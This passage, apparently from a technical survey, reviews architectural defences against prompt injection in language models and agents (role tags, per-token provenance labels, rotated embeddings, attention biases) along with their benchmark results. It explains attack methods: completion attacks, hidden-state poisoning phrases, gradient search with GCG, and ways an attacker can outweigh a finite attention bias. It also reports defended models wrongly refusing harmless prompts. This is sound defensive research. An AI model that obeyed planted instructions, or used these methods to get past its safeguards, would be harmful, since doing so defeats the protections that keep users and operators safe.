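### Recurrent and hybrid models

Some recent models replace many of their attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer has no pairs of positions to mask. Instead, each token updates a memory of fixed size, which later tokens read. *HydraHead* (2026) notes that industrial hybrid models already use one such design, Gated DeltaNet. *SPARE* (2026) gives its update rule as

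$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the memory after token $t$, and $o_t$ is what the token reads from it. $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new token writes to it. The bracketed term is the difference between the token's value and what the memory already holds for its key.

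To see the leak, let every vector be a single number, with $k=q=1$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.5$. The rule becomes $S_t=0.45\,S_{t-1}+0.5\,v_t$. The memory starts at 0, and a page token with value 1 raises it to 0.5. A user token with value 0 then lowers it to 0.225, and an answer token with value 0 lowers it to about 0.10 and reads that value. If the page token's value had been 0, the answer token would have read 0. A mask on the model's attention layers wouldn't stop this leak.

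Untrusted text can also erase a recurrent model's memory of earlier text. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that short phrases could overwrite much of this memory. Some phrases made a 52-billion-parameter hybrid model fail to retrieve earlier text, but pure transformers did not fail in this way.

Engineers had already run into this leak while trying to make training more efficient. In *MaBERT*, Kim and Park (2026) wanted their model to ignore padding, the filler tokens that make texts the same length. The attention layers could mask it, but padding could still change the memory in the Mamba layers, another recurrent design. They therefore set the padded positions to zero before each memory update, and again at the end of the layer because other parts of it could make those positions non-zero. They also had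 to deal with a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens and can carry padding into the real text beside it, after which attention can spread the error to the rest of the text.

Setting a web page's vectors to zero in this way would hide its content but not its length. A Mamba layer's memory fades a little at every step, even when the input is zero, so a longer page would leave less of the system prompt in memory.

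*PackMamba* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train on several unrelated texts in one sequence without letting them affect each other. Only two operations in a Mamba block mix tokens, the convolution and the memory update, so the method changes only those two. The paper also notes that if every operation keeps the texts separate, so does any chain of those operations. The proof for transformers uses the same reasoning.

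Xu and colleagues clear the memory at each boundary, which works for unrelated texts. An agent that cleared its memory after reading a web page would also lose the system prompt, so it needs to save the memory just before the page and restore it afterwards. Metinov and Arziev use a similar technique in a model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. They save the memory and the convolution's recent inputs at the end of a shared text, then start each continuation from its own copy, a method they describe as exact.

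### What a protected answer can't do

If the mask protects the whole answer, the agent can't report the basketball score, and the application might as well delete the page, which would take less computation. A mask is useful only if some positions can attend to the page and others can't, so the designer has to decide which outputs to protect.

One option is to protect only the choice of action by having the agent choose its tools in one pass and read the page in another. Both passes can start from a saved copy of the agent's state after the user's request.

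Under this design, an attacker can still use the page to put a false score or a dangerous link in the summary. If the user asks the agent to email the team's ticket office at the address on the page, the design protects the choice to send an email but not the address, so an attacker can substitute another one.

The protection also limits what the agent can do. A user might ask it to buy tickets if the next game is at home. The agent can't do this unless its choice of action depends on the page. It could do so if it read the summary when choosing its next action, but that would reopen the indirect path through the conversation. The agent also can't refuse a task because of something dangerous on the page, since it decides without reading the page. Designs that give the page to a separate, quarantined model involve much the same tradeoff between protection and capability.

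Cutting attention does much less harm when a task doesn't need the blocked information. Metinov and Arziev built Glance to rank search results and compared two ways of arranging the passages. The first puts all the passages in the shared text, so a sentence planted in one passage could affect the scores of the others. The second puts only the query in the shared text, and the model reads each passage in a separate continuation. A planted sentence can then raise its own passage's score but can't change any other's.

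After training, the separate arrangement scored 0.738 out of 1 for ranking quality on a collection of scientific papers, compared with 0.741 for the shared one. On a second collection, the scores were 0.338 and 0.345. Metinov and Arziev caution against reading much into differences below about 0.02. They didn't test attacks, but the separation follows from how the model runs.

### Separate modules for separate sources

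In 2023, Tiwari and colleagues applied separation to training data by giving each restricted collection of documents its own adapter, a small set of extra layers inside a shared model. For each query, a gate selects the three most relevant adapters that the user may access, and the system takes a weighted average of their predictions.

They tested the design on GPT-2 with 50 Reddit forums as the collections. With all the forums accessible, it reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 38% from the original GPT-2's. Training one model on everything without separation reduced it by 48%. The design added at most 1.9% to the response time, but it needed three GPUs to run the adapters in parallel.

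A gate trained on all the collections could reveal something about a forbidden one through its choice of adapters, so Tiwari and colleagues designed gates meant to use only accessible data. One of them still seems to depend on forbidden data, because it groups all the collections by similarity in advance to save time. A change in a forbidden collection could therefore move an accessible one into a different group and alter which adapters the gate selects. A slower gate avoids this problem by comparing the query with each accessible collection directly.

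Neither gate helps against prompt injection, because the design labels training data, not the prompt. The user's request and the web page still pass through the same attention layers, whichever adapters are active.

Separating the prompt would require separate encoders, which Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem. The protection would then depend on what information the interface between the encoders lets through. The gist-token experiment suggests that an interface that can carry one token's keys and values could pass a complete instruction. An interface limited to yes-or-no answers passes one bit per question, though an attacker who wrote the page may still control that bit.

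## Writing the label into token representations

A hard mask protects an output by preventing the web page from influencing it, so the mask can't help an agent that has to read the page before deciding what to do. In other designs, attention stays the same, but the application writes each token's provenance label into the token's vector, in a form that nobody can produce by typing. Training then teaches the model to use text labelled as coming from the page for information, without following instructions in it.

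None of these designs guarantees noninterference, because the page still feeds into later positions, but they may help in practice. An ordinary model has to infer a token's source from its wording and surroundings, which an attacker partly controls. A model that always receives the true source might learn a rule that clever wording can't override, and it could still read the page.

### Role tags plus training

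These designs grew out of attempts to make role tags work. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reserved special tokens to separate the instruction from the data, and filtered out of the data any text that could disrupt this format. It then fine-tuned the model on a mix of ordinary examples and attacked ones, in which the data contains an extra instruction that the correct answer ignores. On Llama and Mistral models, every handwritten attack tested then succeeded less than 2% of the time. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method behind the adversarial suffixes of Zou and colleagues, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

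Wallace and colleagues extended the idea to several levels of privilege. They wanted the model to follow lower-level instructions that fit with the higher levels, such as a user asking a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, because a model that ignored all lower-level instructions would be safe but annoying. To produce examples, they split a request like "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-level one. For web pages, they trained it to ignore every instruction, whether or not it conflicted with the higher levels.

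The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by up to 63% on Wallace and colleagues' robustness tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that they had left out of the training data. It also refused some harmless requests. For future work, they suggested special embeddings for messages at different levels.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, kept the role tags and changed the training loss. StruQ's loss is $-\log p(y_w\mid x)$, where $x$ is the attacked prompt and $y_w$ the answer to the real instruction. It raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one, $y_l$, which answers the injection. SecAlign trains on both, using direct preference optimisation (DPO):

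$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of it from before this training, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. In the SecAlign experiments, optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, less than a quarter of their success rate against StruQ. However, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking fine-tuned defences of this kind with attacks designed around the model's architecture.

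SecAlign did not change the label itself. A page of 4,000 tokens has a role tag only at each end, so the model has to infer the role of every token in between through attention. Token positions can't replace the label because, as Pant and colleagues point out, they encode where a token is, not who wrote it.

### A learned vector for each role

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, worried that the information in a few role tags would fade over a long text, so they labelled every token. Their method, ISE, adds a second vector to each token's embedding:

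$$x_m=E^{\mathrm{tok}}[t_m]+E^{\mathrm{seg}}[h_m]$$

where $t_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is its role: 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. The table $E^{\mathrm{seg}}$ has one learned vector per role, so every token of the web page gets the same vector added to it. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each vector, that makes only $4\times4{,}096=16{,}384$ new parameters. BERT, a language model from 2018, used similar vectors to distinguish the first of two sentences from the second.

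An attacker can choose $t_m$ but not $h_m$. The word "email" on the page always starts out as its ordinary embedding plus the data vector, and no spelling can replace the data vector with the user vector.

Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B with four fixed attacks designed to make the model output the word "hacked". After training on examples that contained no attacks, the average attack success rate was 49.4% with role tags alone and 33.7% with ISE. The largest drop, from 92.8% to 59.6%, was for the completion attack, in which the planted text contains a fake answer to the user's request followed by a new request.

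When the training data included attacks, role tags alone stopped 99% of standard attacks. Wu and colleagues then tested a variation not seen in training, with text planted both before and after the real data. ISE lowered that attack's success rate from 17.1% to 9.7%. They acknowledge that ISE offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

Zverev and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their ASIDE experiments. They also trained Llama 2 13B with ISE and without attacks in the training data, then ran the same four standard attacks. The ASR was 44.2% with ISE and 45.3% with role tags. The two groups used different versions of the training data and chose their training settings differently, which may explain why their results differ. The discrepancy means that ISE's benefit depends on details that neither group has isolated.

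### Rotating the data

ASIDE also gives every token one of two starting vectors, but the second is a rotated copy of the first. If a token's embedding is $e$, it enters the model as $e$ in an instruction and as $Re$ in data, where $R$ turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees:

$$R\,(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\dots)=(-x_2,\,x_1,\,-x_4,\,x_3,\dots)$$

If token vectors had only two coordinates, a token represented by $(3,1)$ in the user's request would be represented by $(-1,3)$ on the web page. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{10}$, and their dot product is $3\times(-1)+1\times3=0$, so they are perpendicular.

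A rotation needs no new parameters, whereas a second embedding table for data would double the parameters in the embedding layer and need a great deal of training text with its sources marked. A rotation $R$ also preserves lengths and angles, since $Ra\cdot Rb=a\cdot b$ for any two embeddings $a$ and $b$. If "email" and "message" have similar embeddings, their rotated copies are just as similar. A pretrained model therefore keeps most of what it has learned about words and only has to learn to process them in a second orientation.

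A rotation may also be harder to undo than ISE's offset. ISE moves every data token by the same amount in the same direction, so a layer could remove much of the label by cancelling that one direction. ASIDE moves each token differently, and it moves tokens with larger embeddings further. An application with more than two levels of trust could use more rotations, though Zverev and colleagues didn't try this.

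### The SEP score

ASIDE's main results use a measure from an earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025). The paper puts a short request, called a probe, once in the instructions and once in the data. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder", called the witness, appears in the output, the model almost certainly answered the probe.

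Let $w_i$ be the witness for example $i$, $y_i^I$ the output with the probe in the instructions, and $y_i^D$ the output with the probe in the data. The scores are

$$\mathrm{SEP}=\frac{\#\{i: w_i\in y_i^I \text{ and } w_i\notin y_i^D\}}{\#\{i: w_i\in y_i^I\}},\qquad \mathrm{utility}=\frac{\#\{i: w_i\in y_i^I\}}{n}$$

where $\#$ counts examples and $n$ is their total number. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instructions, and also answers 20 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its SEP score is 60/80, or 75%, and its utility is 80%. The two numbers belong together, because a model that ignores nearly every side request can have a high SEP score and be of little use.

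The dataset has 9,160 examples. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special measures, and the more capable model in a family often did worse. GPT-4, for instance, scored 20.8%, while GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. Fine-tuning seven open models with DPO raised their average from 37.5% to 95.5% but cut their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. The researchers took this as a reason to look for changes to the architecture.

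The score measures how often a model ignores simple questions that appear in the wrong place. Nobody has optimised the wording of these questions, so a high score is only weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

### ASIDE's results

For ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models on ordinary instructions, again with no attacks in the training data. SEP scores were 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B) higher than for the same models using role tags. ISE did not consistently improve scores.

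Utility on the SEP examples mostly held steady, but Mistral's fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Mistral, which had the largest gain in separation, had therefore also become much less likely to answer probes wherever they appeared. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle measure of utility, since a separate test of answer quality showed no loss.

They also trained Qwen3 8B with eight different angles. The SEP score rose to 71.4% as the angle approached 90 degrees, then fell towards 180 degrees.

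ASIDE's benefit under attack varied by benchmark and model. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, web pages and tables, ASIDE lowered the attack success rate of all six models, from 14.7% to 4.9% on average. But on the StruQ attacks that plant text at both ends of the data, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models averaged 50.2% with role tags and 49.4% with ASIDE. Qwen3's rate with role tags also had a standard deviation of 17 points across training runs.

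### Following the label through the layers

A label that is clear at the input might disappear before it can affect the answer. To test for this, Zverev and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of the test prompts, they replaced the data with an instruction from another example so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising imperative wording.

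In the model with role tags, the classifier could reliably recover the label only after several layers. With ISE, accuracy began at 100% but fell in later layers to about the level of the role-tag model. With ASIDE, accuracy stayed highest through the later layers.

They next looked for a direction in the hidden states that represents "this is an instruction". This direction was active on 39% of the tokens in instructions planted in the data in the role-tag model, and on 15% in the ASIDE model. The lower figure could mean that the ASIDE model understood the planted text as data, but a simpler explanation is that the direction may partly detect the rotation. The researchers found the direction in that model using instructions with normal embeddings and non-instructions with rotated ones, so a direction that detects rotation would be less active on the planted text, which is also rotated.

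A third test checked whether the ASIDE model had learned during training to undo the rotation of the data, by comparing each model's last-token vector with that of the role-tag model. For ASIDE, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, started near zero, rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and ended around 0.7. For ISE it passed 0.9 at layer 9. Zverev and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't unlearn the rotation. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the similarity between two separately trained role-tag models, which might also differ somewhat.

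### Why a label can fade

The arithmetic of the residual stream gives one reason for fading. After several layers, the vector at a position is

$$x=e+s+u_1+u_2+\dots$$

where $e$ is the token embedding, $s$ is the label vector from ISE, and each $u$ is what a layer has added. Normalisation then divides $x$ by its overall size. Suppose $s$ has length 1. If $x$ has length 10 in an early layer, the label contributes a tenth of that length after normalisation. If the later additions bring $x$ to length 100, the label contributes a hundredth.

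A diluted label is still present, and a layer can detect it if its weights amplify the label's direction. But training has to produce those weights, and they will also amplify anything else that points the same way.

A model can learn how strong to make the label. In *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), each token gets one of four source numbers, and each number has its own vector. The model multiplies that vector by a learned scale $\alpha$ and adds the result to the token's embedding. If token embeddings grow, the next normalisation would shrink the label, but training can increase $\alpha$ to compensate.

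### A new label at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, write the label in again at each layer. Their method is called AIR. If $x_{ij}$ is the vector for token $i$ on its way into layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, the layer receives

$$x'_{ij}=x_{ij}+S_j[k_i]$$

Each layer has its own table $S_j$ of learned vectors, so the label can take whatever form suits the vectors there. The model adds one more label after the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and, in this design, three levels: instructions, data and the model's response. AIR therefore adds

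$$(32+1)\times3\times4{,}096=405{,}504$$

parameters, or about 0.005% of the model. Kariyappa and Suh compare this with the history of position information, which early transformers added only at the input and many later ones use inside the attention of every layer.

The size of the label mattered here too. The label vectors start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, which worked for the two Llama models but gave poor robustness for Qwen2.5 7B. Kariyappa and Suh attribute this to Qwen's much larger intermediate vectors, which the small labels barely changed. Starting with numbers five times as large improved the defence. A label can therefore be too weak for the vectors it is added to. Because AIR adds the labels again at each layer, the falling classifier accuracy in the ISE model is better evidence that labels fade with depth.

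A label added at every layer is still static in Denning's sense, so it doesn't change when the vector's contents do. If the user's second question comes after a web page, AIR keeps adding the "instruction" label to vectors that by then contain material from the page. ISE and ASIDE have the same limitation, although they apply their labels only once. Kariyappa and Suh's tests wouldn't reveal such a problem because they cover single exchanges in which the instruction comes before the data.

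### The three kinds of label under gradient attack

Kariyappa and Suh also ran the most careful comparison of role tags, ISE and AIR. They trained three pretrained models in the same two rounds, first on ordinary instructions and then on examples with injections. The second round used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the correct answer, or DPO. Only the form of the label differed within each row of the table.

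Four handwritten attacks each succeeded at most 1% of the time against every method, so they couldn't distinguish between the methods. The researchers therefore used a faster version of GCG to optimise 100 tokens placed before the planted instruction, on 208 test prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | Training | Role tags | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SFT | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
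| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

AIR had the lowest attack success rate in every row. For Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, the attack succeeded 77% of the time with role tags, 19.9% with ISE and 11.3% with AIR. Kariyappa and Suh describe a steady improvement from labels at the boundaries, to labels on every token, to labels at every layer, but on the 3B model ISE did worse than role tags under both kinds of training. They also report that AIR's attack success rate is 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than the next best method's, but in the last row it is only 1.4 times lower.

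The training method mattered about as much as the label, so a developer who can change only one might do as well to change the loss. With DPO and only role tags, Llama 3.1 8B reached 13%, close to the 11.3% that AIR achieved with SFT. The attack on the DPO models also ran longer, for 200 optimisation steps instead of 50.

AIR reduced the quality of ordinary answers only slightly, except that Llama 3.1 8B with SFT scored 4.2% lower on a test in which another model compares its answers with reference answers.

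In every trial the attacker wanted the model to print exactly "hacked!", and each task was a single exchange without tools. It is unclear whether the ranking would be the same if the attacker wanted a particular tool call with particular arguments, or ran the search for more than 200 steps. Kariyappa and Suh note that individual attacks can succeed even when average results are good, and they claim no formal guarantee.

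### Learned role tags

*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returns to role tags with better training. It freezes the whole model and trains only the embeddings of four new tokens, which mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data. Training makes the model more likely to give the answer it would give without an attack, and less likely to give the answer the undefended model gives under attack.

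On four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the strongest of three handwritten attacks succeeded between 55% and 94% of the time without the learned tags and never with them. On CyberSecEval2, a harder benchmark, attacks still succeeded up to 12.7% of the time with the tags.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the tags work because they are at the boundaries. Moving all four tags to the start of the prompt raised the ASR for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.5% to 23.1%. But an earlier method, DefensiveToken, also reached 0.5% on the same test, and its learned tokens don't mark any boundary. Placement clearly matters within LTBD's training recipe, but a different recipe may not need tags at the boundaries.

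They also tested an adaptive attack in which the planted text imitates the tags in five arrangements. It succeeded at most 0.5% of the time, but the training data had included the same five arrangements, and Zhao and colleagues didn't try a gradient-based attack. In the AIR experiments, ordinary role tags also stopped nearly all handwritten attacks but failed 77% of the time against GCG, so LTBD's near-perfect results don't show how well it would resist an optimised attack.

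### Five levels of privilege

Deployed systems often have more than two or three sources to rank. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Five levels make ten pairs that can conflict. Their model has role tags for each level, ISE vectors on every token, and a version of DPO that demands a wider margin for more serious violations:

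$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta-\delta(i,j)\big),\qquad \delta(i,j)=0.3\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

$\Delta$ is the same difference as in SecAlign's loss. Level 0 is the highest, $i$ is the level of the instruction that should be followed, and $j$ is the level of the one that conflicts with it. The margin is $0.3\times4\times4=4.8$ when a tool output contradicts a platform rule, but only $0.3\times1\times1=0.3$ when it contradicts the user. A web page that overrides the user is the classic indirect prompt injection, so this schedule gives the smallest margin to the conflict that matters most in the basketball example.

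Averaged over the ten pairs, the model followed the higher level in 83.8% of conflicts, compared with 81.4% for standard DPO and 24.5% before training. It wrongly refused 5.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.0% for standard DPO.

Bolliger and Jäger also removed the ISE vectors from a version with a simpler margin. The share of conflicts it resolved correctly fell slightly, from 71.9% to 67.7%, but wrongful refusals rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They suggest that the model could still detect from the tags that a passage had some special status but couldn't match it to a level, so it refused almost anything with that structure. If they are right, labeling each token improved usefulness more than security, because it let the model identify which instructions it was allowed to follow. However, they trained each version only once, so an unlucky run could explain part of the jump in refusals.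 They also didn't test any attacks designed against their method.

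## Letting the label change attention weights

A label in a token's vector affects the answer only if later layers are trained to use it. Two designs from autumn 2026, Provenance-Aware Transformers and Heads of Security, use an attention bias to let the label change attention weights directly. The bias can reduce the weight a web page gets as the model generates its answer, whereas a hard mask would hide the page completely.

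### Outbidding a finite bias

The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so adding a bias $b$ to a token's score multiplies its unnormalized weight by a gate $g=e^b$. A gate of 1 changes nothing, and a gate of 0 is a hard mask.

Suppose a position attends to one trusted token and one untrusted token with equal scores. Without a gate, each gets half the weight. A gate of 0.1 on the untrusted token, which is the same as adding about −2.3 to its score, reduces its weight to $0.1/(1+0.1)$, or about 9%.

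An attacker can recover the lost weight by choosing words that raise the untrusted token's score. A rise of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, cancels the gate's tenfold reduction. Adding more tokens also works, because ten untrusted tokens with the original score together get as much weight as the trusted one. If the context holds a 20-token request and a 4,000-token untrusted page, and all scores are equal, the page gets $400/420$, or 95%, of the weight with the gate and 99.5% without it.

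In general, if $T$ is the set of trusted tokens, $U$ the set of untrusted ones and $s_j$ the score of token $j$, the untrusted share is

$$w_U=\frac{g\sum_{j\in U}e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{s_j}+g\sum_{j\in U}e^{s_j}}$$

For any gate above zero, $w_U$ approaches 1 as the untrusted scores rise, but a gate of exactly zero keeps $w_U$ at zero whatever the page contains.

Scores in real models vary by much more than 2.3. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran the language model Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each attention head. The gap averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. It overstates how easily an attacker can win attention, because the attacker has to beat the trusted tokens that a head already favours, not the lowest-scoring ones. But Hung, Ko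 and colleagues found in *Attention Tracker* that, under attack, certain heads do shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one.

Scores can't rise forever, though. Veličković and colleagues prove a limit that depends on a head's query and key matrices and on the lengths of the vectors, which normalisation keeps under control. If $D$ is the largest possible gap between two scores in a head, and there are $n_T$ trusted and $n_U$ untrusted tokens, then

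$$w_U\le g\,\frac{n_U}{n_T}\,e^{D}$$

If $D$ is 15 in the earlier example of a 4,000-token page and a 20-token request, a bias of about −25 would keep the page below 1% of the weight in that head, whatever its wording, which is a loose kind of enforcement. However, ordinary text produced gaps of up to 32.7 in the larger Gemma 7B, and the limit that can be proved from the weights may be higher still. A bias strong enough to guarantee the cap would also hide most ordinary pages almost completely, so it would have little advantage over a hard mask.

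Maintaining the same protection also requires strengthening the bias by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in page length. A different attention function could avoid this. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies $\alpha$-entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring tokens exactly zero weight. With $\alpha=2$ and 20 trusted tokens that share one score, any token scoring at least 0.05 lower gets zero weight, however many such tokens there are. A bias of −2.3 would then remove all weight from a page of any length if its tokens would otherwise score the same as the trusted ones. But the tokens of a planted sentence would regain weight if they scored 2.3 higher.

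### Provenance-Aware Transformers: one table for every head

Zhang, Huang and Gu, in *Origin Is All You Need*, sort tokens into four "rings". Ring 0 is the system prompt, ring 1 the model's own earlier output, ring 2 the user's input and other permitted content, and ring 3 untrusted external content. Besides the scaled label vector that each token gets at the input, the design adds a second term to the attention score between a token in ring $r_i$ and one in ring $r_j$:

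$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B_{r_i,r_j}$$

The table $B$ has only 16 numbers, and every head in every layer uses the same ones. In the main stage of security training, it starts as follows, with $\delta$ a large positive number:

| Token that attends | To system | To own output | To user | To untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own output | 0 | 0 | 0 | $-\delta$ |
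| User | 0 | 0 | 0 | $-\delta$ |
| Untrusted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training then adjusts the table. The entry for user tokens is meant to weaken the indirect path through the user's question. The system row needs no penalty as long as the system prompt comes first, because the causal mask already stops the system prompt from attending to the page. But if an application inserted a system-level reminder after the page, the reminder could attend to the page and the answer could attend to the reminder, both without penalty.

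Zhang and colleagues say that the table provides an architecture-level guarantee. Whether this is true depends on $\delta$, which they treat as a tuned setting without giving its value. If the trained bias were about −2.3, ordinary variation in the scores could cancel it. If it were several hundred below zero, the exponential would round to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the bias would act as a hard mask.

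### Results and the missing bias

The model first trains on 105,000 general examples with ring labels, so that it learns to do ordinary tasks with the new components in place. It then trains on 60,200 more examples, about 24,000 of which contain a planted instruction that the correct answer ignores.

For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rates in percent were:

| Test | No defence | Same training, no ring components | Provenance-Aware |
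|---|---|---|---|
| SEP (similar to training data) | 32.50 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| PI-Attack | 21.30 | 2.32 | 0.03 |
| DataSentinel | 24.14 | 8.62 | 0.00 |
| Math-Tutor | 17.22 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| GCG (white-box) | 50.71 | 3.19 | 1.44 |
| NeuExe (white-box) | 48.44 | 19.69 | 1.56 |

On SEP, the ring components added almost nothing to training alone. They helped on kinds of task and injection that the training data didn't include. The benefit was largest for Mistral 7B on PI-Attack, where the attack success rate was 17.77% with training alone and 0.03% with the ring components. The DataSentinel figures are less precise than they look. The percentages imply only 58 attacks, so 8.62% is five successes.

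In the two white-box tests, GCG and NeuExe, the attacker could use the model's weights and gradients for 2,000 optimisation steps. NeuExe searches for a trigger string that gets the model to carry out the text around it. Training alone accounted for most of the protection against GCG, but the ring components made a large difference against NeuExe. The paper's text gives 0.87% for NeuExe, while its table gives 1.56%. Both attacks looked for strings that would work across many prompts, so an attacker who optimised a separate string for each prompt would probably do better.

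Zhang and colleagues also set the bias table to zero in the fully trained model, leaving the ring vectors in place. For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate rose from 0.69% to 72.04% on SEP and reached 89.66% on DataSentinel. They conclude that the bias is the main mechanism of the defence and that the vectors alone aren't enough.

The trained model clearly depends on its bias, but other models may not need one, since the same training without any ring components produced an attack success rate of 0.80%. The dependence probably arose because little of the planted text reached the answer when the bias was on, so training didn't push the rest of the model to ignore that text. This doesn't explain why the model without its bias was more than twice as vulnerable as the original Llama, at 32.5%. The general training in the first stage may have made it more likely to follow any instruction it could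 attend to. Mistral 7B's rate on SEP, by contrast, rose only to 8.08% without the bias, well below the original model's 43.47%, so other parts of that model must have learned some resistance.

### When the label marks the attack

Zhang and colleagues made each attacked example by inserting an instruction into a passage. They put the instruction in ring 3 and left the surrounding passage in ring 2, with the user's input. For the basketball page, this would mean labelling the game report as permitted content and only the request to email the conversation history as untrusted.

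An application that could label text this precisely would already have found the attack and could delete it. In Zhang and colleagues' own threat model, the defender doesn't know in advance where the injection is. In practice, the application can identify only the page as a whole as external, so it would have to put all of it in ring 3.

The agent might then be unable to report the score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence suppresses everything in ring 3, including legitimate content. The only ring 3 text in the second stage of training was attacks, so that stage did not train the model to use anything with that label. They suggest dividing retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted rings, but an ordinary page that anyone can edit would still go in the untrusted ring.

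The usefulness test couldn't detect this problem because its 805 open-ended requests don't depend on reading an untrusted page, so suppressing ring 3 removed nothing the model needed to answer them. An AI judge compared the defended Llama's answers with the undefended model's, and the defended Llama won 48.8% of the time, where 50% means equal quality.

The labelling also makes the comparison with other defences unfair. The model trained without ring components could identify the planted sentence only from its wording, while the Provenance-Aware model received a label marking it. That could account for much of the difference on unfamiliar attacks.

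The experiments show that a strong bias can suppress a marked passage regardless of its content. Zhang and colleagues put jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model produce harmful output, into ring 3. The prompts' success rate against Mistral 7B fell from 41.04% to zero, even though the model had not been trained on jailbreaks. It remains unclear whether the design can let an agent use a page's facts while ignoring its instructions.

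### Do attackers have a gradient?

Zhang and colleagues explain the white-box results by saying that the attacker has no gradient signal that could change a token's ring. The attacker does lack that signal, because the application sets the ring and no wording affects it. But the attacker only needs to move the model's output towards the unwanted action, and a finite bias still leaves a gradient they can use to do that.

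In the example with one trusted and one untrusted token, let $w$ be the untrusted token's weight and $s$ its score. The derivative is

$$\frac{dw}{ds}=w(1-w)$$

With equal scores and no gate, $w$ is 0.5 and the derivative is 0.25. With a gate of 0.1, $w$ is about 0.09 and the derivative is about 0.083. The derivative is a third as large, but the attacker can still use it to find which changes would raise the score. With a hard mask, both the weight and the derivative are zero.

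Weaker gradients may not slow the attacker much. GCG uses gradients to rank possible replacement tokens, then tries the highest-ranked ones. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, at least until the gradients are so small that rounding errors alter it. Shilov and colleagues computed gradients through the gates of Heads of Security in the white-box attack that eventually reached a 50% success rate.

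### Heads of Security: a gate for every head

The shared table in Provenance-Aware Transformers treats all heads alike, although heads do different jobs. For example, some copy text from earlier in the prompt, and others help the model follow instructions. When an agent needs the basketball score, its copying heads should attend freely to the page, but its instruction-following heads should attend to it less. Shilov and colleagues therefore let each head learn its own gates.

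Heads of Security has three labels. The system prompt, the user's request and the model's own output are trusted, tool outputs are untrusted, and the special tokens of the chat format are template tokens. If $c_i$ is the label of token $i$, a head computes

$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\log\sigma\big(\gamma_{c_i,c_j}\big)\right)$$

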